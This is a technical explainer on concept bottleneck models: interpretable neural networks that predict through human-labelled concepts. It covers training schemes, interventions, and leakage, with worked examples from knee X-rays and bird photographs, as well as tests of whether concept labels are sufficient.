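# Designing and training neural networks that predict through human-labelled concepts

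## What a concept-based model is and what its builder decides

A concept-based model is a neural network that predicts features that people have named, such as "bone spur" in a knee X-ray or "striped chest" in a photograph of a bird, and uses those predictions to work out its answer. One layer holds a value for each named feature, so a radiologist can read the values, change any they disagree with and see whether the answer changes. The more usual end-to-end model learns to go from pixels to a diagnosis or a species without feature labels, and its intermediate values have no agreed meaning.

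To build a concept-based model, a builder needs training examples with correct answers and concept labels, which record whether, or how strongly, each concept is present. The model's two main parts are a concept encoder, which maps the raw input x to a value for every concept, and a classifier head, which maps those values to the answer y. If the head receives only the concept values, the model is called a concept bottleneck model. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name. Some builders add a side channel, which carries unlabelled information from the input to the head.

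### Faces and animals in 2009

Researchers built concept-based models before the name existed. *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification* (Kumar, Berg and colleagues, 2009) describes a system for deciding whether two photographs show the same person. The team trained 65 small classifiers, each for one describable trait such as "smiling", "gray hair" or "eyeglasses", and fed the scores for both photographs to a final classifier that returned "same" or "different". Labelling was the limiting step, since every trait needed at least 1,000 labelled faces. The team gave each labelling job to three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers and kept a label only where all three agreed, which produced over 125,000 labels in a month for less than $5,000. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test, the system made about 24% fewer errors than the best earlier method.

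Many cues to a person's identity have no concise description, so Kumar and colleagues also trained classifiers on resemblance to reference people (a mouth like this person's, a nose like that one's). Using traits and resemblances together cut errors by about 32%, which suggests that the 65 named traits did not cover all the useful information in a face.

Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, aimed instead to recognise animals for which the system had no training images. Their dataset, which ISTA's *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* describes, has 30,475 images of 50 kinds of animal and a table of how strongly people associate each of 85 attributes with each animal. A system that has learned to detect the attributes on some animals can recognise an animal it has not seen from that animal's row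 in the table. People supplied the step from concepts to answer, and the labels described whole classes rather than individual images.

End-to-end networks soon became more accurate than these systems, and the approach did not return as a general method until Koh and colleagues' work in 2020. In *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 papers on concept bottleneck models and counted two from 2020 and 50 from 2025. More than 80% of the papers use only images, so most of what is known about these models comes from work on images.

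### One input, two concepts

A very small task is enough to show the mechanics. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use one with two binary concepts and the rule y = c₁ OR c₂: the answer is 1 if at least one concept is present. Their inputs are lists of numbers with no everyday meaning. It is easier to picture x as a knee X-ray, c₁ as "bone spur", c₂ as "narrowed joint space" and y as "refer the patient to a specialist". (The referral rule and the values below are invented for illustration.)

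Suppose an X-ray shows a bone spur and a joint space of normal width. The true concepts are c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0, and the right answer is 1. The concept encoder g turns the image into two probabilities, ĉ₁ = 0.2 and ĉ₂ = 0.1, where the hat marks a predicted value. The head f adds them and returns 1 if the total exceeds 0.5. This head computes OR exactly on true concept values, because they add up to 0 only when both concepts are absent. For this X-ray the predicted total is 0.3, so the model's answer, ŷ = f(g(x)), is 0, which means no referral.

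The answer is wrong, and the concept layer shows why. A radiologist who can see the spur sets ĉ₁ to 1 and leaves ĉ₂ unchanged. The total becomes 1.1 and the answer becomes 1, without retraining. In an intervention such as this, a person replaces a predicted concept value and the model recomputes the answer. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) allows the user to override any subset of the concepts.

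The obvious use of interventions is to correct mistakes. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) adds, in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, that an expert can also supply a concept as a hint before the model processes the image, which nobody could do by editing pixels. Interventions also help with debugging. In the example, the head gives the correct answer when it receives correct concept values, so the fault lies in the encoder. If the head had returned 0 for a spur and a normal joint space, the head would need fixing.

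An intervention changes a number inside the model but does not affect the patient. Koh and colleagues illustrate the difference with swelling, which may accompany severe arthritis without causing it. Correcting a wrong value for "swelling" can still improve the predicted grade, but the changed prediction does not imply that reducing the swelling would treat the arthritis.

### Why not explain a finished network?

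A developer who already has an accurate end-to-end model might prefer to keep it and look for concepts inside it. TCAV, a method from 2018, does this without changing the network. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) sets out the steps. The developer picks a layer of the network, whose activations for an input form a vector z, and collects images with and without bone spurs. A simple classifier then learns weights w and an offset β so that w·z + β is positive when a spur is present. The weights define a direction in the layer, and the developer measures how sensitive the score for "refer" is to movement along that direction.

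Looking for concepts in a model that is already trained avoids retraining, but it gives up the ability to intervene on them. Koh and colleagues point out that even if a direction predicts "bone spur" well, we still don't know how to alter the activations so that only this concept changes. This makes it hard to test whether the network's answer depends on the concept. The University of Cambridge lecture course *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that explanations of finished models may be wrong about the model, and that different methods often disagree.

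Predicting the concepts alongside the answer does not solve the problem either, because the answer is not computed from the predicted concepts. Suppose a network has one output for "bone spur" and another for "refer", both computed from the image. If the radiologist changes the spur output from 0.2 to 1, the referral does not change.

### Four encodings of a concept

The encoding is the form in which a concept reaches the head. The encoder's probability of 0.2 for a bone spur could arrive in any of four forms:

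| Encoding | Value for "bone spur" | Value after a person marks the spur as present |
|---|---|---|
| Binary value | 0 | 1 |
| Probability | 0.2 | 1 |
| Logit | −1.39 | a high score, such as 3.5 |
| Vector | (−0.4, 2.6) | (2, 1) |

The model gets the binary value by rounding the probability at a threshold, here 0.5. A logit is the unbounded score from which the network computes the probability p. It equals ln(p / (1 − p)), so a probability of 0.2 corresponds to a logit of ln 0.25, or about −1.39. Intervening on logits is awkward because no finite logit corresponds to a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Koh and colleagues therefore replaced the logit of a present concept with the 95th percentile of that concept's logits in the training data, and the logit of an absent one with the 5th.

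In the common design for concept vectors, the encoder produces one vector for "present" and one for "absent" and mixes them according to the concept's probability. If the vectors are (2, 1) and (−1, 3) and the probability is 0.2, the head receives 0.2 × (2, 1) + 0.8 × (−1, 3) = (−0.4, 2.6). An intervention that sets the probability to 1 changes this to (2, 1). Real vectors are longer (Parisini and colleagues use 16 numbers per concept), and the encoder computes both vectors anew for each input, so the vector for "bone spur present" can differ from one X-ray to the next.

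The head of a hard model receives binary values, that of a soft model receives probabilities, and that of a logit model receives logits. Papers use these names inconsistently. Parisini and colleagues reserve "hard" for models whose parts are trained separately and "soft" for models whose parts are trained together. Kůr and colleagues classify logit models as "concept embedding models", a name most papers reserve for models that use vectors. Espinosa Zarlenga counts even models with side channels as concept bottleneck models. Anyone comparing results therefore has to check what each model's head received.

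### Bits of information about the answer

Two quantities from information theory make it possible to say how much a concept tells about the answer. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits; a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Suppose that in the running example the two concepts are independent and each is present in half of all X-rays. The four combinations are then equally likely, and three of them lead to a referral:

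H(y) = −(0.75 × log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.25) ≈ 0.811 bits.

This is less than a coin toss because "refer" is already a good guess.

Mutual information, written I, is the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. If the radiologist learns that a spur is present, the answer is certain and 0 bits of uncertainty remain. If there is no spur, the answer depends on the joint space, and 1 bit remains. Each case occurs half the time, so an average of 0.5 bits remains, and I(c₁; y) = 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits.

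The same holds for c₂. Together the two concepts determine the answer, so they provide all 0.811 bits, more than the 0.62 bits their separate scores add up to. A builder who ranks candidate concepts one at a time can therefore underrate them. The extreme case is the rule "exactly one of the two", where each concept alone provides 0 bits about the answer but the pair provides 1 bit.

Concept labels are sufficient when they carry nearly all the information about the answer that the input carries. Researchers call such a set "complete", and Espinosa Zarlenga writes the condition as I(y; x | c) ≈ 0, meaning that the input adds almost nothing about the answer once the concepts are known. The X-ray example meets this condition with both labels. Without the joint-space label, the image still carries 0.5 bits of information about the answer that a head can't get from the true value of c₁ alone. If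 a trained model's learned value for "bone spur" carries more information about the referral than the true label's 0.311 bits, it must contain something besides the spur, which is called leakage. On real data nobody knows the exact probabilities, so researchers have to estimate all these quantities from samples.

### The decisions, in order

1. Labels. The builder chooses the concepts and finds someone, or some other model, to label them. Knab and colleagues separate the choice of vocabulary from the work of tying each word to patterns in the data. The list has to be sufficient for the task and still short enough for a person to read.

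2. Head. A linear head gives each concept one weight for each possible answer, which is easy to inspect, and OR needs nothing more. No linear head can express "exactly one of the two" from the two binary values; used there, it would be a misspecified head, too simple for the true relation between concepts and answer. Parisini and colleagues advise training several heads on the true concept labels, starting with a linear one. Poor accuracy from the linear head alone is ambiguous, because missing concepts produce the same symptom. If a more flexible head succeeds with the same labels, the labels were fine.

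3. Encoding. Binary values leave the least room for anything besides the concept, and vectors leave a great deal. Whether that room is a danger or a resource is a matter of open disagreement between Parisini and colleagues and Espinosa Zarlenga.

4. Training. The encoder and the head can learn separately, one after the other, or jointly. Joint training needs a concept weight, λ, which sets how much correct concepts count relative to correct answers. At λ = 0 the concept labels have no influence, and the result is an end-to-end model.

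5. Checking. Concept accuracy is how often the model predicts the concepts correctly, and task accuracy is how often it gets the final answer right. Espinosa Zarlenga adds a test of whether answers improve as a person supplies more true concept values, since a model can predict concepts well and make little use of them. An end-to-end model trained on the same data gives a useful estimate of how much accuracy the input allows.

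6. Use. Interventions pay off when people can judge the concepts more easily than the answer. A birdwatcher may be sure of a wing's colour and unsure of the species. If nobody will read or correct the concept layer, the builder has much less reason to pay for the labels, and another kind of model may serve better.

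## Training on knee X-rays and bird photographs

Most later work on concept bottleneck models starts from the experiments that Koh and colleagues ran in 2020. They trained bottleneck models in three ways on two image tasks, compared them with end-to-end networks, and measured how the predictions changed when someone corrected the concepts. Image networks have improved a great deal since then, so the accuracies are out of date, but the differences between the training schemes still matter to anyone building these models.

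To convert an ordinary network, the builder only has to resize one of its layers to have one unit per concept and add a loss that penalises each unit for differing from its concept label. Everything up to that layer becomes the encoder, and the rest becomes the head.

### Ten ratings for each knee

The X-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people with knee osteoarthritis or at high risk of it. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 data points from 4,172 patients. Each data point is one knee at one visit, and no patient appears in both the training and the test data. The network predicts the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a radiologist's rating of how severe the disease is.

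The ten concepts are also radiologists' ratings on ordered scales. They cover bone spurs and hardened bone on the thigh bone and shin bone, and narrowing of the joint space, each rated separately for the inner and outer sides of the knee. Radiologists use such features to assign the grade, so the task suits a concept-based model unusually well.

The dataset has 18 concepts of this kind. The team dropped eight, including cysts and calcification, because each was absent from at least 95% of the training X-rays. The encoder had too few positive examples to learn from, and keeping the rare concepts made the predicted grades less accurate.

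The team also merged grades 0 and 1, leaving a scale from 0 to 3, because the concept labels had gaps. Radiologists had rated most of the concepts only for people with a grade of 2 or more in at least one knee at some visit. The team followed earlier researchers in entering zeros for everyone else, so the concepts could not separate most knees of grade 0 from knees of grade 1.

### One description per species

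The bird photographs come from the CUB dataset, which has 11,788 images of 200 species, with 312 yes-or-no attributes labelled for each image. Each image's labels came from one crowdworker with no special knowledge of birds, so one worker might call a belly red where another would call it rufous. To reduce these inconsistencies, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs have the label "black wings", every crow photograph gets that label. They then kept only the 112 attributes that at least ten species had after the vote.

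The vote removes real differences between photographs along with the noise. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the voted labels with the original ones and found that the two agree on about 82% of image–attribute pairs. Among labels that the crowdworkers marked as definite, agreement rises only to 84%, so unsure workers are not the main cause. In 64–65% of the conflicts, the worker saw an attribute that the vote then erased, for example when males and females of a species differ and one sex dominates the photographs. In the rest, the vote assigned an attribute that the worker did not mark, often because the bird's pose hid it.

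Most photographs of black terns show black underparts, but a few show white ones, as Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*. The majority vote labels every black tern as having black underparts. A model that correctly detects white underparts may then name the wrong species, and a user who changes the concept to white to match the photograph can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Shin and colleagues warn that the same step would be worse on data about people. A model trained to predict occupations from data in which most physicians were white might recognise an Asian physician only by getting their race wrong.

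Voting also makes it easy to score well on concepts without detecting them. All photographs of a species share one list of attributes, and no other species has the same list. A model that recognises the species can therefore get all 112 attributes right, even when the wing is out of view. When Saralajew and colleagues trained bottleneck models on the voted labels, concept accuracy was 94.6% against those labels and 81.1% against the per-image labels.

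Another version of the model computes each concept score from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so a score can be traced to a spot in the photograph. With voted labels, the spot lay near the right part of the bird for 80% of head and bill concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The model was using the head, which identifies the species well, to predict attributes of the body, wings and tail. Training on per-image labels changed the figures to 59% and 46%.

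Saralajew and colleagues also gave several simple classifiers the crowdworkers' labels for all 112 attributes of each image, and the best one named the right species for 37.5% of the test photographs. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models, working from pixels, reached about 76% to 80%. Part of the gap comes from errors in the labels, and yes-or-no labels also omit shades of colour and shape that an image contains. The gap is still large enough that a builder should not credit a CUB model's accuracy to its concepts without checking.

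### Three ways to train the encoder and the head

Write L_C for the concept loss, added up over all the concepts of an example, and L_Y for the loss on the final answer. Each sum Σ runs over the training examples. The three schemes are:

- Independent training: the encoder g minimises Σ L_C(g(x), c), and the head f minimises Σ L_Y(f(c), y). The head learns from true concept values, although in use it receives predicted ones.
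- Sequential training: the encoder learns in the same way and then stays fixed as ĝ. The head minimises Σ L_Y(f(ĝ(x)), y), so it learns from predicted values.
- Joint training: the encoder and head together minimise Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)].

With independent or sequential training, the answers have no influence on the encoder. With joint training they do, and λ sets how strongly the concept labels hold the encoder in place. Suppose training could arrive at either of two encoders. Encoder A gives a concept loss of 2.0 and an answer loss of 0.5, and encoder B gives 1.0 and 0.7. At λ = 0.01 the totals are 0.52 for A and 0.71 for B, so training favours A, with its worse concepts. At λ = 1 they are 2.5 and 1.7, and B wins. (The numbers are invented.)

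Setting λ to 0 gives the end-to-end model. As λ grows without limit, no improvement in the answers can make up for even slightly worse concept predictions. The encoder then learns what it would have learned from the concept labels alone, and the head adapts to its output, which is equivalent to sequential training. Training sequentially is a better way to get this result than using a very large λ, because Parisini and colleagues found that training often fails at values above about 10. They also found that each type of model has its own range of λ in which leakage is lowest.

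Koh and colleagues chose a λ of 1 for X-rays and 0.01 for birds, the values that gave the best task accuracy on validation data while keeping concept accuracy high. The difference is smaller than it looks, because λ multiplies the loss of every concept separately. At a λ of 0.01, the 112 bird concepts have a combined weight of 1.12, while ten X-ray concepts would have only 0.1. The two tasks also use different kinds of loss, so a λ chosen for one dataset can't be assumed to suit another.

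The team based the remaining choices on earlier networks that had done well on each task. For X-rays they used a ResNet-18 encoder, a squared-error loss and a three-layer head. For birds they used a larger Inception-v3 encoder and a linear head. Bird attributes are absent about nine times as often as they are present, so the team weighted each concept's loss to stop the encoder from mostly predicting "absent".

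### What the bottleneck cost in accuracy

The X-ray columns below give root mean square error, measured in grades on the 0-to-3 scale for the answer and in standard deviations of the ratings for the concepts. The bird columns give the share of wrong predictions. Lower is better in every column.

| Model | X-ray grade | Bird species | X-ray concepts | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.240 | 0.529 | 0.034 |
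| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.243 | 0.527 | 0.034 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.199 | 0.543 | 0.031 |
| End-to-end | 0.441 | 0.175 | – | – |
| End-to-end, with concepts as extra outputs | 0.425 | 0.162 | – | – |

On X-rays, the sequential and joint models did slightly better than the end-to-end model, and the independent model was indistinguishable from it given the variation between its training runs. On birds, adding the bottleneck raised the error from 17.5% to about 24% with independent or sequential training. Joint training removed nearly two thirds of that increase.

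The joint model's advantage on birds needs some caution, because its encoder can adjust the concept values to help the head. Saralajew and colleagues tested this effect in their patch-based model. Adding the loss on the answers let a simple classifier predict species from the concept scores with 55% accuracy instead of 43%, but concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%. Koh and colleagues' joint model, however, had the lowest concept error on birds. Voted labels may explain the difference, because a network that takes in the whole photograph can improve its concepts by recognising the species, so the two losses conflict less.

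The network in the last row of the table, which predicts the concepts as extra outputs alongside the answer, had the lowest error on birds. Someone who wants concept labels only to improve accuracy, and doesn't need interventions, can use them this way.

Concepts are also harder to recover from a network trained without concept labels. Linear classifiers trained to predict the concepts from the end-to-end model's activations had an error of 0.68 on X-rays, against about 0.53 for the bottleneck models, and 9.3% on birds, against about 3%.

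### Correcting concepts on X-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert's corrections with the dataset's labels. For X-rays, they could enter the true ratings directly. To choose the order of corrections, they corrected each of the ten concepts alone on validation data and ranked them by how much the grade prediction improved. They used the same order for every test image. Correcting two concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

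Most of those corrections came from a single radiologist's ratings, whereas two radiologists had graded each X-ray and settled many of their disagreements with a third. The result therefore hints that one radiologist working with the model could do better than either alone, though the team did not test this with people.

Birds need more steps, because the heads of the sequential and joint models receive logits, which call for the percentile method:

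1. Run the trained encoder on the training photographs and find the 5th and 95th percentiles of each attribute's logits.
2. At test time, ask the expert about a group of related attributes, such as wing colour, so that one answer settles "red wing", "black wing" and the rest.
3. Set the whole group at once, with the 95th percentile for the attribute that is present and the 5th for the others, and run the head again.

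The percentiles keep corrected values within the range of the head's training inputs, but the method is crude. Suppose the 95th percentile for "striped breast" is 2 and the encoder gives a photograph a logit of 4. An expert who confirms the stripes lowers the logit to 2, and the implied probability drops from 98% to 88%. The method also works poorly for rare attributes. Some of the 112 attributes belong to only ten of the 200 species, or about 5% of the photographs. Even with a perfect encoder, the 95th percentile for such an attribute is close to the lowest logit among the photographs that have it, so marking the attribute "present" sets its logit near that minimum.

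Corrections had not improved the joint logit model's answers. To test whether the logits were the cause, Koh and colleagues trained a joint model with the same λ whose head received probabilities. Corrections did improve this model's answers, although its error before any corrections was higher, at 22.4% instead of 19.9%. The percentile method remains in use for models with unbounded scores. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, found that it can reduce accuracy when concepts are missing. When only a quarter of the bird attributes were available, correcting more of them made a joint logit model less accurate.

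Corrections can also raise the error when body parts are hidden. If an attribute was not visible in a test photograph, Koh and colleagues set its corrected value to 0, meaning absent. Although an expert could not confirm the colour of a hidden wing, marking it absent conflicts with the voted labels used to train the head, which give a black tern black wings in every photograph. Shin and colleagues tested this on photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing. Setting hidden attributes to 0 raised the error to more than seven times its starting level. An interface for corrections needs a "can't tell" option that leaves the predicted value unchanged.

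The order of corrections also matters. Koh and colleagues randomly chose which groups of bird attributes to correct, while Shin and colleagues started with the attributes whose predicted probabilities were closest to 0.5. Halving the error took 12 corrections with the second method and 43 in random order. Ranking the attributes this way requires no additional runs of the model.

### Why independent training gains most from corrections

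On both tasks, the independent model had the lowest error once the team had corrected all the concepts, because the heads had learned from different values. Suppose the grade always equals the rating for joint-space narrowing, and the encoder predicts half the true rating. A sequential head learns to double its input, while an independent head learns to pass it on unchanged. Before correction, the encoder outputs 1 for a knee with a true rating of 2, so the sequential head correctly returns 2 and the independent head returns 1.

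When a radiologist enters the true rating of 2, the independent head returns 2, but the sequential head doubles it to 4, which is off the scale. The sequential head learned to compensate for the encoder's error, and it still does so after the radiologist corrects that error. Real encoders' errors are less regular, but the X-ray results followed the same pattern. The independent model was slightly worse before any corrections and better after all ten corrections.

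Shin and colleagues also found that models with independent training generally gained most from corrections on CUB. On SkinCon, a set of skin-disease images with expert concept labels, corrections increased the error of models with sequential or joint training. They suspect that the SkinCon concepts leave out too much. With every concept corrected, the error was still about 29% on SkinCon but zero on CUB. Zero error is expected on CUB, because a full list of voted attributes identifies the species.

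A low λ can make corrections harmful even when the concepts are good. Koh and colleagues trained a joint X-ray model at λ = 0.01 as a control, and replacing its concept values with the true ones slightly increased the error. Because the concept labels had so little weight in training, the encoder had learned values that helped the head predict the grade but matched the named concepts poorly. A true rating for "bone spur" was therefore on a different scale from the values the head had learned to use. Checking the final grades would not have revealed this mismatch.

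When the team replaced the three-layer X-ray head with a linear one, task accuracy before corrections stayed about the same, but corrections helped less. They found this surprising and did not explain it. In the independent model, the encoder cannot be the cause, because it is trained separately from the head. Errors in the predicted concepts probably hide the linear head's weakness. If the grade depends on a combination of concepts, such as spurs and narrowing together, a linear head misgrades some knees even when the ratings are perfect. Those errors have little effect on accuracy while the ratings are noisy, but they are the only errors left once the ratings are corrected. In joint training, leakage may also contribute, because Parisini and colleagues found that too simple a head usually increases it.

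### The same birds in new places

An end-to-end model can use anything in the image that correlates with the label, including the background. To test whether predicting through concepts reduces this reliance on the background, Koh and colleagues built TravelingBirds, a variant of CUB in which they cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background. In the training images, each species had its own type of background, so robins might all appear against the sky. They shuffled the pairings for the test images, so robins might all appear on grassy plains instead.

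The end-to-end model misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent models and 49.6% for the sequential model. The attributes helped somewhat because species share them. Every attribute belongs to at least ten species, so each attribute appeared in training against at least ten kinds of background, while each species appeared against only one.

The bottleneck models were only partly protected, as all of them made at least twice as many errors as on ordinary CUB, and their concept error also doubled, to about 7%. One would expect this if the encoder partly recognises the species, from the background among other things, and predicts that species' usual attributes. Koh and colleagues caution that the benefit depends on the concepts and on what changes between training and testing. A concept found in only one species would be as closely tied to the background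 as the species itself.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with newer models. Before any corrections, plain bottleneck models were still more accurate on the shuffled backgrounds than designs that give the head a vector for each concept, including the team's own. When the team removed some of the concepts, its vector model did best.

### When few, clean concepts save data

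The sequential model needed only about a quarter of the X-ray data to match an end-to-end model trained on all of it. There was no comparable saving on the bird photographs. The joint model did slightly better than the end-to-end model when data were scarce, but the independent and sequential models did worse than the end-to-end model at every dataset size.

A quarter of the X-ray training set is about 5,300 images. Labelling each one with ten concepts and a grade takes about 59,000 labels, compared with about 21,000 grades for the full set. Using fewer images with more labels is worthwhile if images are expensive and labels are cheap. Koh and colleagues argue that this is often true in medicine, since a new image may require a costly or invasive procedure, while a doctor already looking at an image can add a few ratings at little extra cost.

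They also calculated the saving for a simple case. The input X consists of d independent, normally distributed numbers. The k concepts are linear functions of the input plus noise, C = XB + ε₁, and the answer is a linear function of the concepts plus noise, Y = Cb + ε₂, where ε₁ has variance σ_C² and ε₂ has variance σ_Y². To simplify the algebra, they assume that the columns of B are at right angles to one another and that each column, like b, has length 1.

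The end-to-end model is a single linear regression from X to Y. The independent bottleneck model consists of two regressions, one from X to C and one from C to Y, each fitted on a separate sample of n examples. Even the best possible predictor makes errors because of the noise. A model's excess error is the additional mean squared error that results from estimating its coefficients from limited data.

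For large n, the end-to-end model's excess error is about d(σ_Y² + σ_C²)/n, since it estimates d coefficients from answers that contain both kinds of noise. The bottleneck model's excess error has two main parts. Its encoder contributes about dσ_C²/n, because concept labels contain only the concept noise. Its head contributes at most about kσ_Y²/n, because it has only k coefficients to estimate. Dividing the bottleneck model's total by the end-to-end model's gives the bound:

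excess error of bottleneck / excess error of end-to-end ≤ ((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

In an invented example with d = 1,000 input numbers, k = 10 concepts, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the bound is (0.01 × 1 + 0.1) / (1 + 0.1) = 0.11 / 1.1 = 0.10, so the bottleneck model has at most a tenth of the excess error. Excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the bottleneck model needs about a tenth as many examples to do equally well.

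The bound rises if either condition fails. It is 1.01 / 2, or about 0.51, if the concept labels are as noisy as the answers (σ_C² = 1), and 0.6 / 1.1, or about 0.55, if the labels stay clean but there are 500 concepts. X-ray grading, with ten concepts, fits the favourable case better than CUB, which has 112 attributes labelled by single crowdworkers. The formula does not predict the measured saving of three quarters, since real encoders are far from linear. *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Partial Concept Bottleneck Model (CBM)* (2024) extends this kind of analysis to models with labels for only some of their concepts, and proves that they generalise better than standard concept bottleneck models.

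In Koh and colleagues' bound, the ratio never exceeds 1, so the bottleneck model never does worse than the end-to-end model. This follows from the assumption that the input X affects the answer Y only through the concepts C, which makes the concept labels sufficient for predicting Y. If Y also depended on a part of the input that the concepts left out, the bottleneck model's error would level off above the end-to-end model's, no matter how many examples the builder collected.

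## Testing whether the concept labels are sufficient by removing some

A builder can check whether the concept labels leave out something important before training an encoder. Parisini and colleagues recommend a test that starts from the true concept labels and the correct answers:

1. Train a linear head to predict the answer from the true labels.
2. Train more flexible heads on the same labels, for example small neural networks with one and then two hidden layers.
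3. Train an end-to-end model on the raw inputs, to estimate how much accuracy the input allows.
4. Compare their accuracies on examples that none of them saw in training.

The heads are small and cheap to train. The end-to-end model costs more, but the builder will need it later anyway.

The concept labels C are sufficient when I(Y; X | C), the information that the input X gives about the target Y beyond what C gives, is close to 0. This is hard to estimate when X is an image, so the test compares accuracies instead.

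### Two ways to score 75%

Suppose there are three independent binary concepts, c₁, c₂ and c₃, each present in half of the examples, and the answer is 1 when at least two of them are present. Only c₁ and c₂ are labelled. In half of the examples c₁ and c₂ agree, and the answer equals their shared value. In the other half they disagree, and the answer equals c₃, so the head can be right at most half the time. The best possible accuracy is therefore 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%.

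A linear head also scores at most 75% on the rule "exactly one of the two", since it can get only three of the four combinations right. Here the labels are complete and the head is too simple. The linear head's score cannot distinguish the two problems, but a lookup table can. For each combination of concept values, the builder records how often the answer is 1:

| c₁ | c₂ | Majority of three, c₃ missing | Exactly one of two |
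|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 0% |

Choosing the more common answer in each row of the table gives 75% accuracy on the majority task and 100% on the other. With enough data to estimate these percentages accurately, no head that receives the same binary values can do better. A more flexible head would therefore solve the second task but could not exceed 75% on the first, which needs another label.

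Lookup tables work only for short lists of concepts. Ten binary concepts give 1,024 combinations, while the 112 bird attributes give more than 10³³, almost none of which occur in the data. Longer lists need a flexible head. A poor score is then weaker evidence that concepts are missing, because the head may have had too few examples. One way to check is to train the head on half of the data and then on all of it. If accuracy is higher with all of the data, more examples may help.

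### Reading the results

"High" and "low" in this table are relative to the other models on the same task, and apply only when the gap is larger than the variation between repeated training runs.

| Linear head | Flexible head | End-to-end model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The labels are probably sufficient, and a linear head will do |
| Low | High | High | The labels are probably sufficient, but the linear head is misspecified |
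| Low | Low | High | Concepts are missing, or the labels contain many errors |
| Low | Low | Low | The input may not determine the answer, or the models need more data |
| High | High | Low | The labels contain information that the input lacks, or the end-to-end model is poor |

Labelling errors look like missing concepts because both reduce the head's accuracy in much the same way. To tell them apart, the builder can have several people relabel a small sample. If the head does much better on the labels they agree on, the existing concepts need more careful labelling before the builder adds new ones.

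### Removing labels on purpose

Parisini and colleagues removed concepts from five datasets to see what happens when labels are known to be missing. One is a version of the majority task in which the concepts are related. Each concept is present when an underlying, normally distributed number is positive, and any two of these numbers have a correlation of 0.25. The first two concepts then agree more often than chance, with probability

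1/2 + arcsin(0.25)/π ≈ 0.580.

When the other two concepts disagree, they still don't help predict the third, so the best possible accuracy without its label is 0.580 + 0.420 × 0.5 ≈ 79%. The team measured 78.6%. The correlation helps only a little because two of the concepts are informative about the third mainly when they already determine the answer.

Removing concepts lowered the accuracy of heads trained on the true labels from 1.000 to 0.836 on CUB and from 0.999 to 0.840 on images of skin lesions. The two reduced scores can't be compared directly. Random guessing among 200 bird species is right 0.5% of the time, but in a hypothetical medical dataset where 80% of lesions are harmless, always answering "harmless" is right 80% of the time.

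In 14 of 15 comparisons, models trained with fewer concepts had more leakage, which the team measured by comparing the information in learned and true concept values. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives an example that shows why. Suppose a model has to tell cats from dogs using only the concepts "fur" and "tail". Both animals have both, so the true labels are useless for the task. But if the encoder makes the probability of "fur" slightly higher than that of "tail" for cats, and slightly lower for dogs, the head can use the difference to tell them apart. Joint training encourages this because it improves task accuracy a lot and barely reduces concept accuracy.

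A user who sees high probabilities for fur and tail cannot tell that the tiny difference between them decides the answer. If the user confirms both concepts by setting them to 1, the difference disappears and the answer may change.

### Why the bird labels seem sufficient

CUB's perfect score before the removals is weak evidence that the attributes explain a photograph's species. Each of the 200 species has one list of attributes, set by vote, so the head only has to match 200 lists to 200 names. Any table of class-level labels allows a perfect score if no two classes have the same row.

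The per-image labels are a better test. Saralajew and colleagues' best classifier reached only 37.5% on them. It was a neural network with two hidden layers, and boosted decision trees did no better, so a misspecified head is unlikely to explain the low score.

Papers disagree about whether CUB's concepts are complete because they use different labels. Havasi and colleagues, who used the voted labels, treat the concepts as complete, while Saralajew and colleagues call them incomplete. A builder should therefore check that when a concept differs between examples with the same answer, its labels differ too. The knee X-rays pass this check because two knees of the same grade can have different ratings for bone spurs.

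With the voted labels, heads scored 83.6% on CUB even after the removals, slightly more than the 82.5% that Koh and colleagues' end-to-end model reached from the photographs. This doesn't establish that the reduced set is sufficient, because the two models can be right about different birds. Removing attributes leaves some species with identical lists, though photographs may still show differences between them.

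A stricter check, closer to the definition of sufficiency, is to train another model on both the raw input and the true concept labels. If it clearly beats the best head trained on the labels alone, the input contains useful information that the labels miss.

### Turning the comparison into a score

A completeness score expresses the result as a single number, usually between 0 and 1. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced one for judging concepts found inside a finished network. They measure how strongly each concept appears in a hidden layer. A small network then tries to reconstruct the layer's activations from these concept scores alone, and the rest of the original network turns the reconstruction into an answer. The score is

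η = (best accuracy from the concepts − chance accuracy) / (accuracy of the full network − chance accuracy).

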